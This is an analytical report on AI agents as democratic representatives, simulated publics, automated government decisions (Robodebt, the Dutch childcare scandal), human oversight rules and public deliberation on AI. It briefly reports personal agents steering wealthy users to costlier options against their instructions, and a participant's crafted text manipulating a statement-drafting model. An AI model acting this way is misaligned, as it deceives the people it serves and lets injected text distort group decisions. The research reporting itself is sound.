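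Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested the idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The researchers trained language models on the choices of half the volunteers and on their personal details, such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices from their personal details.

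The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 70.4 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 69.4 for Mistral, 69.3 for Falcon and 50 for guessing. The models also beat a tougher baseline, the "bundle rule", in 21 of 24 comparisons. This rule assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. It makes no prediction when both policies come from the same candidate, but the models were still right 65 to 77 percent of the time in those cases.

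An accuracy of 76.7 percent is poor for a representative, though it is good for a forecast. If its errors were independent, a twin with that accuracy would predict ten votes in a row correctly only about 7 percent of the time. Two volunteers with identical personal details would also get identical predictions, however much they disagreed. Newer models may be more accurate, but they cannot detect differences between people that are missing from the data.

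Richer data about a person help an AI agent predict their views. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a study that gave a model a two-hour interview with each participant. The model predicted participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as they repeated their own. Two hours is a lot to ask of busy people, though one interview could be used for many votes.

Predictions can be more useful for estimating totals than individual choices. When Gudiño and colleagues took a random 5 percent of the volunteers, the sample's choices accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in the policies' popularity. Adding predicted choices for other volunteers raised this to about 75 percent.

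But totals go wrong if the model predicts one side's views more accurately, and all six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists. Suppose 45 percent of residents support a proposal, and their twins correctly predict the views of 80 percent of supporters and 60 percent of opponents. Their predictions would add up to 58 percent support (0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.4). They would be correct for 69 percent of residents but wrong about which side has a majority. Gudiño and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready for use in a full system of this kind.

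### What makes a good representative

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) judge an AI representative by its effect on the group's decision. The agent represents a person well if the decision is worth as much to the participants as it would have been had that person taken part, even if the agent doesn't use the words she would have used.

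Researchers trained models to predict the critiques that participants in a Habermas Machine experiment wrote of draft statements. One participant had objected that a severe tax would drive wealthy people out of the country. The larger trained model, which had not seen this critique, wrote that the tax should not be so severe as to make people leave. When the trained models' critiques replaced those of all the participants, estimated approval of the final statement fell little or not at all. The estimate came from another model, not from the participants.

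If agents are judged by results, one could represent a dissenter badly and still pass because the group would have ignored her anyway. When the researchers replaced only one person's critique, the final statements were about equally similar to the original whichever model they used, probably because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques.

Asking people whether their agent represents them is not a reliable test either. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared agents that learned from people's choices with agents that followed their written instructions. People who chose the instructed agent believed on average that it did better, but it did worse. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) found that people who had helped to shape an agent endorsed its views as their own despite clear differences. A safer test is to have people vote on a sample of questions before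 they see how their agents voted.

### The pluralistic agents study

Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested agents that interview someone and then argue for that person in a group (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 2026). They began with personas simulated by language models. In 1,000 discussions, the agents wrote rules for swarms of AI agents, and they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round.

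The researchers therefore switched to budgets, where giving more to one priority means giving less to another. On AI and privacy, for example, the agents divided 100 percent among requiring consent, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data and giving people ownership of their data. In each round, every agent sent one message, and then an AI "policy writer" revised the group's budget.

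To measure influence, the researchers compared the budget each persona wanted beforehand with the group's final one:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the absolute differences between the two budgets)

If a persona's preferred split is 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group settles on 25 percent for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80.

The main experiment had 5,947 discussions, after the researchers dropped 53 in which models refused to discuss biological research. They randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and underlying models. The sizes in this table come from a second experiment of 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's Gemini models.

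| Change | Effect on similarity in the Gemini experiment |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | +0.36 points |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | +0.34 points |
| Stating the persona's preferred numbers | +2.45 points |
| Exaggerating those numbers | +2.12 points |
| Speaking one place later in each round | +0.44 points |
| More analytical arguments | No significant effect |

The pattern was the same in the main experiment, except that exaggerated numbers did significantly worse than accurate ones. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not differ significantly from one another.

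These effects are sizeable relative to the benefit of being represented at all. In the Gemini experiment, a persona's budget scored 75.0 points for similarity to its own group's result and 68.8 for similarity to the results of other groups on the same topic, so being represented was worth about 6.2 points. If the effect of length is constant, writing 100 words per message instead of 5 adds about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of being represented.

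An organiser can remove some of this inequality by giving everyone the same model and word limit and by rotating the speaking order. Controlling what people tell their agents is harder. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) uses game theory to analyse people who strategically reveal their preferences to their own agents. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies a more direct attack, in which a participant writes text designed to make the model that drafts the group's statement amplify one view or suppress another.

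### What 746 people preferred

Anthis and colleagues then recruited Americans for a study whose hypotheses they had preregistered. Each of the 746 participants included in the analysis tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order. In direct discussion, the participant debated with four agents playing personas. In the pluralistic process, an agent interviewed the participant and then debated in their place. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone.

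No participant deliberated with another person, so the study compares ways of interacting with machines and provides little evidence about whether agents could replace a citizens' assembly. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among people, which they had not experienced.

On average, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, the pluralistic process 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Most preferred to take part themselves. They rated both direct discussion and agents higher than the single AI on procedural fairness, with no significant difference between the first two.

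The researchers report that agents closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the fairness gap. The satisfaction figure comes from a questionnaire given after each process. When participants compared all three processes directly, agents closed only about 58 percent of the gap (0.33 of 0.57 standard deviations).

Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion. One complained of having "no agency", and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents had a more favorable view of being represented, compared with speaking for themselves. These agents also had more influence, so everyone has a reason to ask for a less cooperative one. Four in five participants were at least moderately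 worried about manipulation.

### Simulated publics

In silicon sampling, researchers use language models as survey respondents. This is cheap, and the totals can look realistic, but the simulated respondents agree with one another too much. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found a narrower spread of opinion than in real data on every survey question it examined, with the simulations keeping only about 24 percent of the variance.

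This uniformity hides minority views within groups. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) compared real and simulated answers about abortion in many demographic subgroups of a large American survey. In 40 percent of the subgroups, more than 95 percent of real respondents gave the same answer. GPT-4 and a large Llama model produced that level of agreement in 80 percent of the subgroups. If 70 percent of older Amsterdammers support scoring welfare applicants, a simulation could make them look unanimous.

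Simulations can also rely on crude assumptions about people based on where they live. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared simulated answers with a survey of 30 European countries. Averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries estimated a country's opinion better than the simulation did. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) warns that simulated populations can flatten or caricature identity groups, and so reinforce stereotypes.

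Adding simulated respondents reduces random error but not the model's bias. If the same model produces every answer, a sample of 10,000 looks more precise than one of 1,000 but has the same bias.

A simulated public is more useful for rehearsal. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues propose testing designs for deliberation in simulations before trying them on people. Jarrett and colleagues intended their agents for a similar purpose, and insist that any final evaluation involve real humans.

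### Drifting towards the model's own views

An agent may start with the right opinion and lose it during a debate. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) gave agents Republican or Democratic backgrounds and asked them to rate their views as they argued. They added a "default" agent, told only that it was American, to show the model's own leaning. The partisan agents moved towards the default agent's view, even when it was absent. Even pairs of Republican agents became more moderate, whereas like-minded people tend to become more extreme when they talk to each other. When the researchers retrained the model to have a different bias, the agents drifted towards that bias instead.

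Those experiments used GPT-3.5 and other models of its time. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) also found that Republican agents moved towards Democratic positions. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that personalities assigned to recent models faded towards the model's default over 100 turns, but it measured tone, not political opinion.

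Agents with real owners show signs of the same problem. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents join discussions for absent users. The agents either write opinions from a stored profile alone or interview the user about the topic first. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between opinions in the same discussion was 0.745 when agents used only the profile and 0.649 after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from profiles opened with the same phrase. Longer profiles did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from interviews, but it suggests that when the model lacks information about a person, it gives its own usual answer.

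When AI agents debate on people's behalf, an agent that drifts from the views of the person it represents can appear to have been persuaded. If a thousand residents use the same model, its leaning can affect all of their agents and so the result. An organiser could check for drift by having some agents debate only with agents that share their views. If those agents still change position, opposing arguments cannot be the reason.

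### Time, scale and confidential information

The best argument for AI representatives is that they could take part when people would not. A resident who has no evening free for a meeting about welfare rules may reasonably prefer an imperfect agent to having no say. The argument is weaker if officials count the agents' participation as public turnout. Low and colleagues warn that agents could distort a decision by misrepresenting their users, while making participation look broad.

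Anthis and colleagues add that agents could discuss information that companies and governments cannot readily share, such as details of a security weakness, though they did not test this. If an agent cannot tell its owner what it learned, she cannot judge whether it was right to change its position and has to trust whoever runs it. That trust calls for caution, because *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes personal agents that recommend more expensive options to users they infer to be wealthy, even when a user asks them not to.

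People represented by an agent also lose some of the benefit of deliberating, because they aren't there to learn from the discussion. In the study of 746 people, participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them. That difference is small, but these participants rated the process while it was running, so they were following it, whereas someone whose agent joins fifty discussions a year will not follow most of them.

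Her instructions will also go out of date. Habermolt lets users correct everything their agents write and emails them a weekly reminder, yet only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion. A correction changes what the agent does next but not its earlier contributions to similar discussions, so its owner has to correct each of those by hand. Hidalgo raised the possibility of giving preferences an expiry date, which would be a sensible default. An agent could also abstain when its owner has not discussed the topic with it.

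Nobody can hold an agent to account as they would a human speaker. A councillor who breaks a promise can lose her seat, and a member of a citizens' assembly has to face the others at her table. Jarrett and colleagues say they do not advocate using their agents as substitutes for human accountability. The lack of a real speaker matters most for first-hand testimony. If a councillor asks a welfare recipient what happened after an investigator knocked on her door, the recipient can answer from memory. Her agent can only repeat what she has already told it, ask her, or make something up.

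## Who decides, and who answers for the decision

When an AI representative argues or votes, an institution still makes the decision. Software could instead make the decision itself, and many people are open to the idea. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 IE University survey in which 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75 percent in China, but 40 percent in the United States and 31 percent in the United Kingdom.

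### The case for letting a machine decide

Two caseworkers may treat the same application differently, while software applies one rule to everyone. Sparks and Jayaram (2021), in *Rule by Automation*, see a political benefit in this. Applicants may feel they have to please an official with wide discretion, and a fixed rule removes some of the official's power over them. Governments already use red-light cameras and fraud-detection software partly to avoid the need for discretion.

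Software may also decide more accurately than people. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) cites research suggesting that algorithms can make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges and that AI can diagnose patients better than many doctors. It adds that an algorithm is often easier to correct than a person. A city can change every later decision by editing one line of code, instead of having to change the habits of 500 caseworkers.

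A third argument for government by AI is that a machine has no career to protect. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) opposes such government but lists this supposed neutrality among the main arguments for it.

Finally, supporters can compare the machine with existing governments. Parent (2026), in *Democracy as a scaled collective intelligence process*, cites a study that found American political decisions systematically favoured elite interests over citizens' preferences. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks why majority voting should not be replaced with a more reliable instrument if voting is also an imperfect guide to what people want.

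### Suppose the machine is reliably good

Objections based on the mistakes of present systems weaken as those systems improve. A harder test is to imagine a machine that always recommends what most residents would endorse after long and careful study.

Even if a machine's decisions were accurate, a city would need some way to know that. It can check the machine's forecasts against later events, but not the machine's value judgements. The best available evidence for those would be what residents conclude when they study a question themselves, so the city would have to keep holding deliberations, at least on a sample of decisions, to know that the machine was still reliable.

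Consistency is worth more when the rule is good, but a published points system applied by clerks provides much of the same benefit.

The argument from neutrality is weaker, because the people who control a machine have interests even if the machine has none. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that informs decisions about pretrial detention. The chief executive of the company behind it could tell engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness and so affect decisions in dozens of American jurisdictions, which no single judge could do. Somebody could later alter the reliable machine even if nobody misuses it now.

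The weakness of existing institutions is a good reason to consider machine analysis, but a government that makes poor decisions may also be poor at buying, testing and switching off software.

None of this shows that the machine should rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund puts the objection to rule by experts this way: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Others, including Richard Arneson, think the right to rule depends only on results, which would mean the reliable machine should govern. Opponents of machine rule therefore need to name something besides results that matters.

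### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. People may still be present, and the machines need not have aims of their own. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces the scope for both.

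Danaher separates this worry about opacity from the more familiar one about hidden data collection. People might consent to every use of their data and still be unable to follow how a system reached its decision. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any shelf with room. This saves space and time, but workers can no longer find anything without the software. Danaher fears that a series of steps that each looked efficient could make public decisions similarly hard for people to follow.

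He thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a system uses, though not every detail of the calculation. Telling them that it "identifies likely tax evaders" is not enough. Human review may not help, because some systems are too complex to review and others make sense only to specialists, whose review would replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts. An AI assistant that interprets the official system for each citizen has a similar drawback if the citizen simply trusts the assistant.

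Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, so a large enough gain in accuracy or fairness could justify governments' use of algorithms despite some loss of understanding.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy because it leads to violations of people's rights and of rulers' obligations, not because it is objectionable in itself. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. This is a fair challenge to arguments about a government run entirely by software. It matters less for a city council that adopts a scoring system, because the council still has obligations and an opaque system can cause it to break them.

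If the reliable machine could explain itself in plain language, much of the worry about understanding would disappear. The worry about participation would remain.

### The duty to give reasons

Lazar argues that good aims are not enough to justify power. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it, and citizens must be able to tell that they meet these conditions. A government that followed every rule in secret would fail this last requirement, because nobody could hold it to the rules. Lazar therefore thinks officials owe explanations to the whole political community. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, focus instead on the person affected by a decision. They argue that decision-makers owe that person proper consideration, and that using an opaque system can violate this duty.

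Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, holds that opacity is a defect whatever a system's measured accuracy. Even a reliable machine may receive the wrong facts about an applicant, such as another person's income, and she can spot the error only if she knows what the machine relied on. If the machine were always right to refuse her, an explanation could not help her overturn the refusal, but she might still want to campaign against the rule, and for that she would have to know what the rule is.

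Telling an applicant that she would have qualified with €50 less income shows her how to pass the test, but not why the limit exists. Publishing a system's code helps only people who can read it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that both approaches leave citizens dependent on others, and proposes explanations designed for public scrutiny instead.

Asking a language model for its reasons is not a reliable way to learn how it reached its answer. Parent points out that the model produces a plausible explanation, which may have nothing to do with the process behind the answer. Parent concedes that people also invent reasons after the fact, but others can question them in conversation. An official can avoid the problem by justifying the decision herself and defending it.

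### Someone to blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". A machine that learns may cause harm nobody could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame its makers or users. For public agencies this gap is smaller than it seems. The law can make an agency liable in advance, much as it makes employers liable for what their staff do. The people who chose the system, set its task and handled complaints are also usually easy to identify.

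A more practical danger is that a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A reliable machine would rarely make a mistake, but when it did, somebody would need the authority to apologise, pay compensation and change the system. This is a reason to name a responsible official before a system goes into use, not to reject all automation.

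### The claim to self-rule

The argument from self-rule holds up best under this test. A well-meaning foreign governor might run a country's hospitals better than its elected government could, and citizens would still have grounds for complaint. Lazar explains this complaint by arguing that power places some people above others, and that authorisation by those subject to it restores some equality. Authorisation also lets a community shape its own institutions instead of living under imposed ones. He accepts that very important aims can sometimes override these concerns, for example in an emergency.

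Citizens could authorise a machine to make decisions. If they understand its task, can limit it and can take the power back, they arguably govern themselves through it, as they do when a parliament sets up an independent central bank. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* casts doubt on this, because it bases legitimacy on informed consent and argues that there is no way to verify that a language model has treated everyone's input equally.

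The power to withdraw can also become unusable. If a city relies on a machine for twenty years and loses the staff who knew how to do the work, residents can vote to switch it off but will have nothing to put in its place. To keep the choice open, a city should have people decide some cases throughout that time.

Governments have long delegated decisions to people who know more. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* draws on American administrative law, which limits what agencies may do even where they are more expert than Congress and the courts. Legal limits should likewise apply to machines, even where their knowledge is superior.

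### Accountability for reasonableness

The best-known account of what an institution owes people when they disagree about values comes from health care. In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked when an insurer can legitimately refuse to cover a treatment. Because reasonable people disagree about how to share limited care, Daniels and Sabin proposed four conditions for a fair process, which they called "accountability for reasonableness".

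England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which new treatments the National Health Service should fund, adopted the four conditions in its guidance on social value judgements.

| Condition | What it requires | What NICE does |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The public can see each decision and the reasons for it | Publishes draft and final guidance with its committee's reasoning |
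| Relevance | Fair-minded people would accept the reasons as relevant to sharing limited care | Considers evidence of benefit, cost and stated social values |
| Revision and appeals | People can challenge a decision, and new evidence can change it | Consults on drafts, hears appeals and reviews old guidance |
| Enforcement | Someone ensures that the body meets the other three conditions | Answers to ministers and the courts |

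NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one year in full health counts as 1. A drug that costs £30,000 more than existing care and adds 1.5 QALYs costs £20,000 per QALY. For many years NICE usually accepted treatments below £20,000 per QALY and asked for stronger reasons as the figure approached £30,000.

In 2006 NICE restricted Alzheimer's drugs to people with moderate disease. It had given the manufacturers a version of its economic model that they could not run with different assumptions. One of them, Eisai, went to court, and in 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that fairness required NICE to provide a fully working version. In 2011, after reviewing new evidence, NICE recommended the drugs for mild disease too. The court's reasoning suggests that an agency that relies on a computer model should let critics run it, as well as read about it.

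The four conditions make a decision easier to challenge but do not determine what it should be, so two agencies could meet all of them and reach opposite conclusions about the same drug. The conditions do not require that patients have a vote, and somebody still has to decide which reasons count as relevant. Politicians can also change the values from outside the process. In December 2025 the British government announced that NICE's range would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000, as part of a deal on medicines with the United States.

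### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 Australia ran a welfare debt scheme, known as Robodebt, that failed all four conditions. The software compared the fortnightly income people had reported to the welfare agency with the annual income in their tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not provide other evidence, it divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight.

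Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of a year and receives A$500 in benefits each fortnight. She then finds work and earns A$2,000 a fortnight. She earns A$26,000 that year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, someone who earns A$1,000 is entitled to only A$50. The software would calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and owed A$5,850, although she had reported everything correctly.

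Staff had previously looked into such mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. The new scheme removed most of that work and left people to disprove the debt, sometimes with records from years earlier. This let the government pursue far more cases. Officials and ministers, not the software, chose this method because they expected it to save money.

The checks that should have stopped the scheme failed. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income this way was unlawful without new legislation, but the proposal that went to the cabinet did not make this clear. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not resolve whether the scheme was legal. Tribunal members began to rule against the debts that year, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions and the government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The government conceded only in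 November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, known as Robodebt, unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, which had heard from the families of people who killed themselves after receiving debt notices, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". It found that Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. He rejects that finding. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, but several had already left and could not face penalties.

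The software did the calculation officials had asked for, so a more accurate algorithm would not have solved the main problem. The calculation relied on an unlawful assumption, and the software let officials apply that assumption to hundreds of thousands of people before a court examined it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials still reviewed individual cases, but this did not protect families. The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report by Amnesty International, found that these staff received no information about why an application had scored highly. The model based its scores partly on whether applicants had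 Dutch nationality, a practice the Dutch data protection authority found unlawful and discriminatory.

The model influenced whom the administration investigated, but the harshest part of the system was a rule that people had made. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a family received €10,000 and failed to prove that it had paid the last €200 of its own share, the administration could demand the whole €10,000. It also stopped payments to entire groups of parents because it suspected their childcare agency of fraud. It labelled many people as deliberate offenders, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans.

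Parliament had passed strict laws and wanted action on fraud, particularly after a 2013 scandal about benefits paid to people in Bulgaria. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A legal adviser inside the tax administration warned in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but managers did not act on her advice. The national ombudsman also recommended compensation that year.

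In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed the government, parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won, and he stayed in office. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Resignation is a weak form of accountability if voters re-elect the same leader, though the voters here also had other issues to consider. Compensation and a change in the law matter more to the parents, but both came years after the first warnings.

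### Green's critique of human oversight

A common response to such failures is to require a person to check the machine's output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policies of this kind. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff be able to override the algorithm, and others require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

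Green finds two flaws in policies that require people to oversee algorithms. First, people generally cannot provide this oversight, because they struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong and automation bias makes them accept some of its mistakes. Second, the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because agencies can point to the reviewer as a safeguard. When something goes wrong, frontline staff get the blame instead of the people who bought or built the system.

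He proposes moving the main check to the institution, before a system goes into use. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This order is sensible because, as *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues, the question of whether a system should have power over people comes before the question of whether it uses that power fairly. Amsterdam's Participation Council asked whether Smart Check should have such power, while the city worked mainly on the system's fairness.

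In Green's scheme, what an agency has to show depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Calculating a fixed pension from verified records needs little discretion, so a well-tested program might do it alone. Deciding whether a family has a good excuse for a missing document needs more discretion. An agency should not use an untrustworthy algorithm in the hope that a reviewer will catch its errors.

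Robodebt would probably have failed such a review. The agency would have had to publish its averaging method and the legal basis for it, and any welfare lawyer or casual worker could have pointed out that many people's income varies during the year. The Dutch case is less clear. A review might have exposed the use of nationality, but the all-or-nothing rule was not part of the algorithm, and a public angry about fraud might have approved of strict enforcement. Democratic approval therefore cannot replace courts that protect unpopular minorities.

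The proposal also has drawbacks. Publishing the signs of fraud that a model uses may help people avoid detection, and few residents will read a long justification. An agency could reserve the full procedure for systems that can seriously harm people, and have a mini-public examine those systems.

*From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) suggests involving citizens after adoption as well. Its "democracy-in-the-loop" approach lets participants question and contest an AI tool while they use it, and deliberately slows the tool down to give them time to think. The researchers tried this in four workshops, in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin. The workshops experimented with deliberation tools, so they provide little evidence about whether citizens could oversee a benefits system.

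### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

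An agency could seemingly avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve every score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. In 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough.

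The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

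Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could cause, who will oversee it and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then notify the supervisory authority of the results.

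These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as assessing benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

Article 27 resembles the first stage of Green's proposal but does not include the second. An agency has to tell the authority what it found, but it does not need public approval or evidence that its overseers catch mistakes. Article 14 is closer to the kind of rule Green criticises, although its reference to automation bias shows that lawmakers knew of the problem.

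The Act might also have missed Robodebt. Its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people, such as dividing an annual income by 26. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, covers simple formulas as well as machine learning. An agency that wants to prevent another Robodebt should therefore review any automated system that can seriously affect people, whether or not it counts as AI.

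### Three mandates for public panels

An institution that asks a public panel for advice also has to decide how binding that advice will be. Ohren and colleagues list unclear mandates among the reasons panels have had limited influence. They also cite a distinction between "tamed consultation", where a panel lends symbolic legitimacy to a decision already made, and models that give citizens real power to decide.

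| Mandate | What the institution must do | Who answers for the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Receive the advice | The institution | It can ignore the panel without explanation |
| Reply-required | Answer each recommendation in public, with reasons | The institution | It can give empty reasons |
| Binding | Carry out the recommendations | Unclear, unless the law settles it | Nobody can vote the panel out |

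An advisory mandate suits early work, when an agency wants to learn which concerns it has overlooked. It is less suitable once a proposal is finished, because members may spend months on recommendations that officials never discuss.

East Belgium, a small German-speaking region, has a permanent system that requires politicians to respond to citizens' recommendations. A council of 24 citizens chooses subjects for larger assemblies, whose members are drawn by lot. The regional parliament and government must then discuss an assembly's recommendations with its members and give reasons for rejecting any of them. NICE also gave reasons when it rejected a recommendation from its Citizens Council, a panel of 30 members of the public. In 2006 most of the panel thought NICE should sometimes exceed its usual cost limits to save people in immediate danger of death. NICE declined to adopt such a rule,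 explaining that spending more on these patients would leave less for others. Because NICE stated its reason, members who disagreed could argue against it.

Binding mandates are rare. The Polish city of Gdańsk used one for citizens' assemblies on subjects such as flooding and air pollution, after its mayor promised to carry out any recommendation with at least 80 percent support. Winterthur's culture committee also makes binding funding decisions, but within a fixed budget. Such limits matter because a panel disbands when its work is done. If its decision goes badly, its members cannot lose an election, and officials can say they only did as they were told. A binding mandate is therefore easiest to defend for a narrow question with a capped cost, where courts can still review the result.

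For most value-laden decisions, a duty to reply to the panel seems the best default. It leaves the decision with people whom voters and courts can hold to account, but makes the panel harder for them to ignore. The reply has to address the panel's reasons as well as its conclusion.

Officials can also be required to respond to a machine's recommendations. But if caseworkers have to write a justification only when they depart from a score, following it becomes the easier choice. An agency can reduce this pressure by asking for a short reason whether caseworkers follow the score or depart from it, and by not accepting the score itself as the reason.

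## Public deliberation on decisions about AI

Governments and companies also have to make decisions about AI itself, such as how a chatbot should behave, who may use a powerful model and how fast to build the next one. People disagree about the values at stake, as they do over how to allocate kidneys, but several things make AI a harder subject for a mini-public.

AI changes quickly. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, as DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* points out, while France's climate convention took almost nine months to finish its work. A company may replace a model before a panel has finished deliberating about it. A few companies also hold much of the knowledge the panel would need, and they have a stake in what it decides. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) adds that companies can exploit differences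 between countries' laws, so one country's panel may have little influence over a model that people use worldwide.

Experts also disagree about basic facts. A transplant doctor can tell a panel roughly how long patients live with a new kidney, but AI researchers dispute whether future systems could escape human control. Nobody has a long record of such forecasts to check against what happened. A panel can partly avoid this problem by answering conditional questions. It may be unable to judge how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon, but it can say how strong the evidence of safety should be before a company releases the model.

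### What AI companies have asked the public

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme, describes several company exercises in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality | Online small-group deliberation |
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | Votes on short statements in Polis |
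| OpenAI, 2023 | 10 teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways to gather public input on AI | Grants for prototypes |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people | Chatbots | Deliberative Poll |
| Meta and five other companies, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | AI agents | Online Deliberative Poll |

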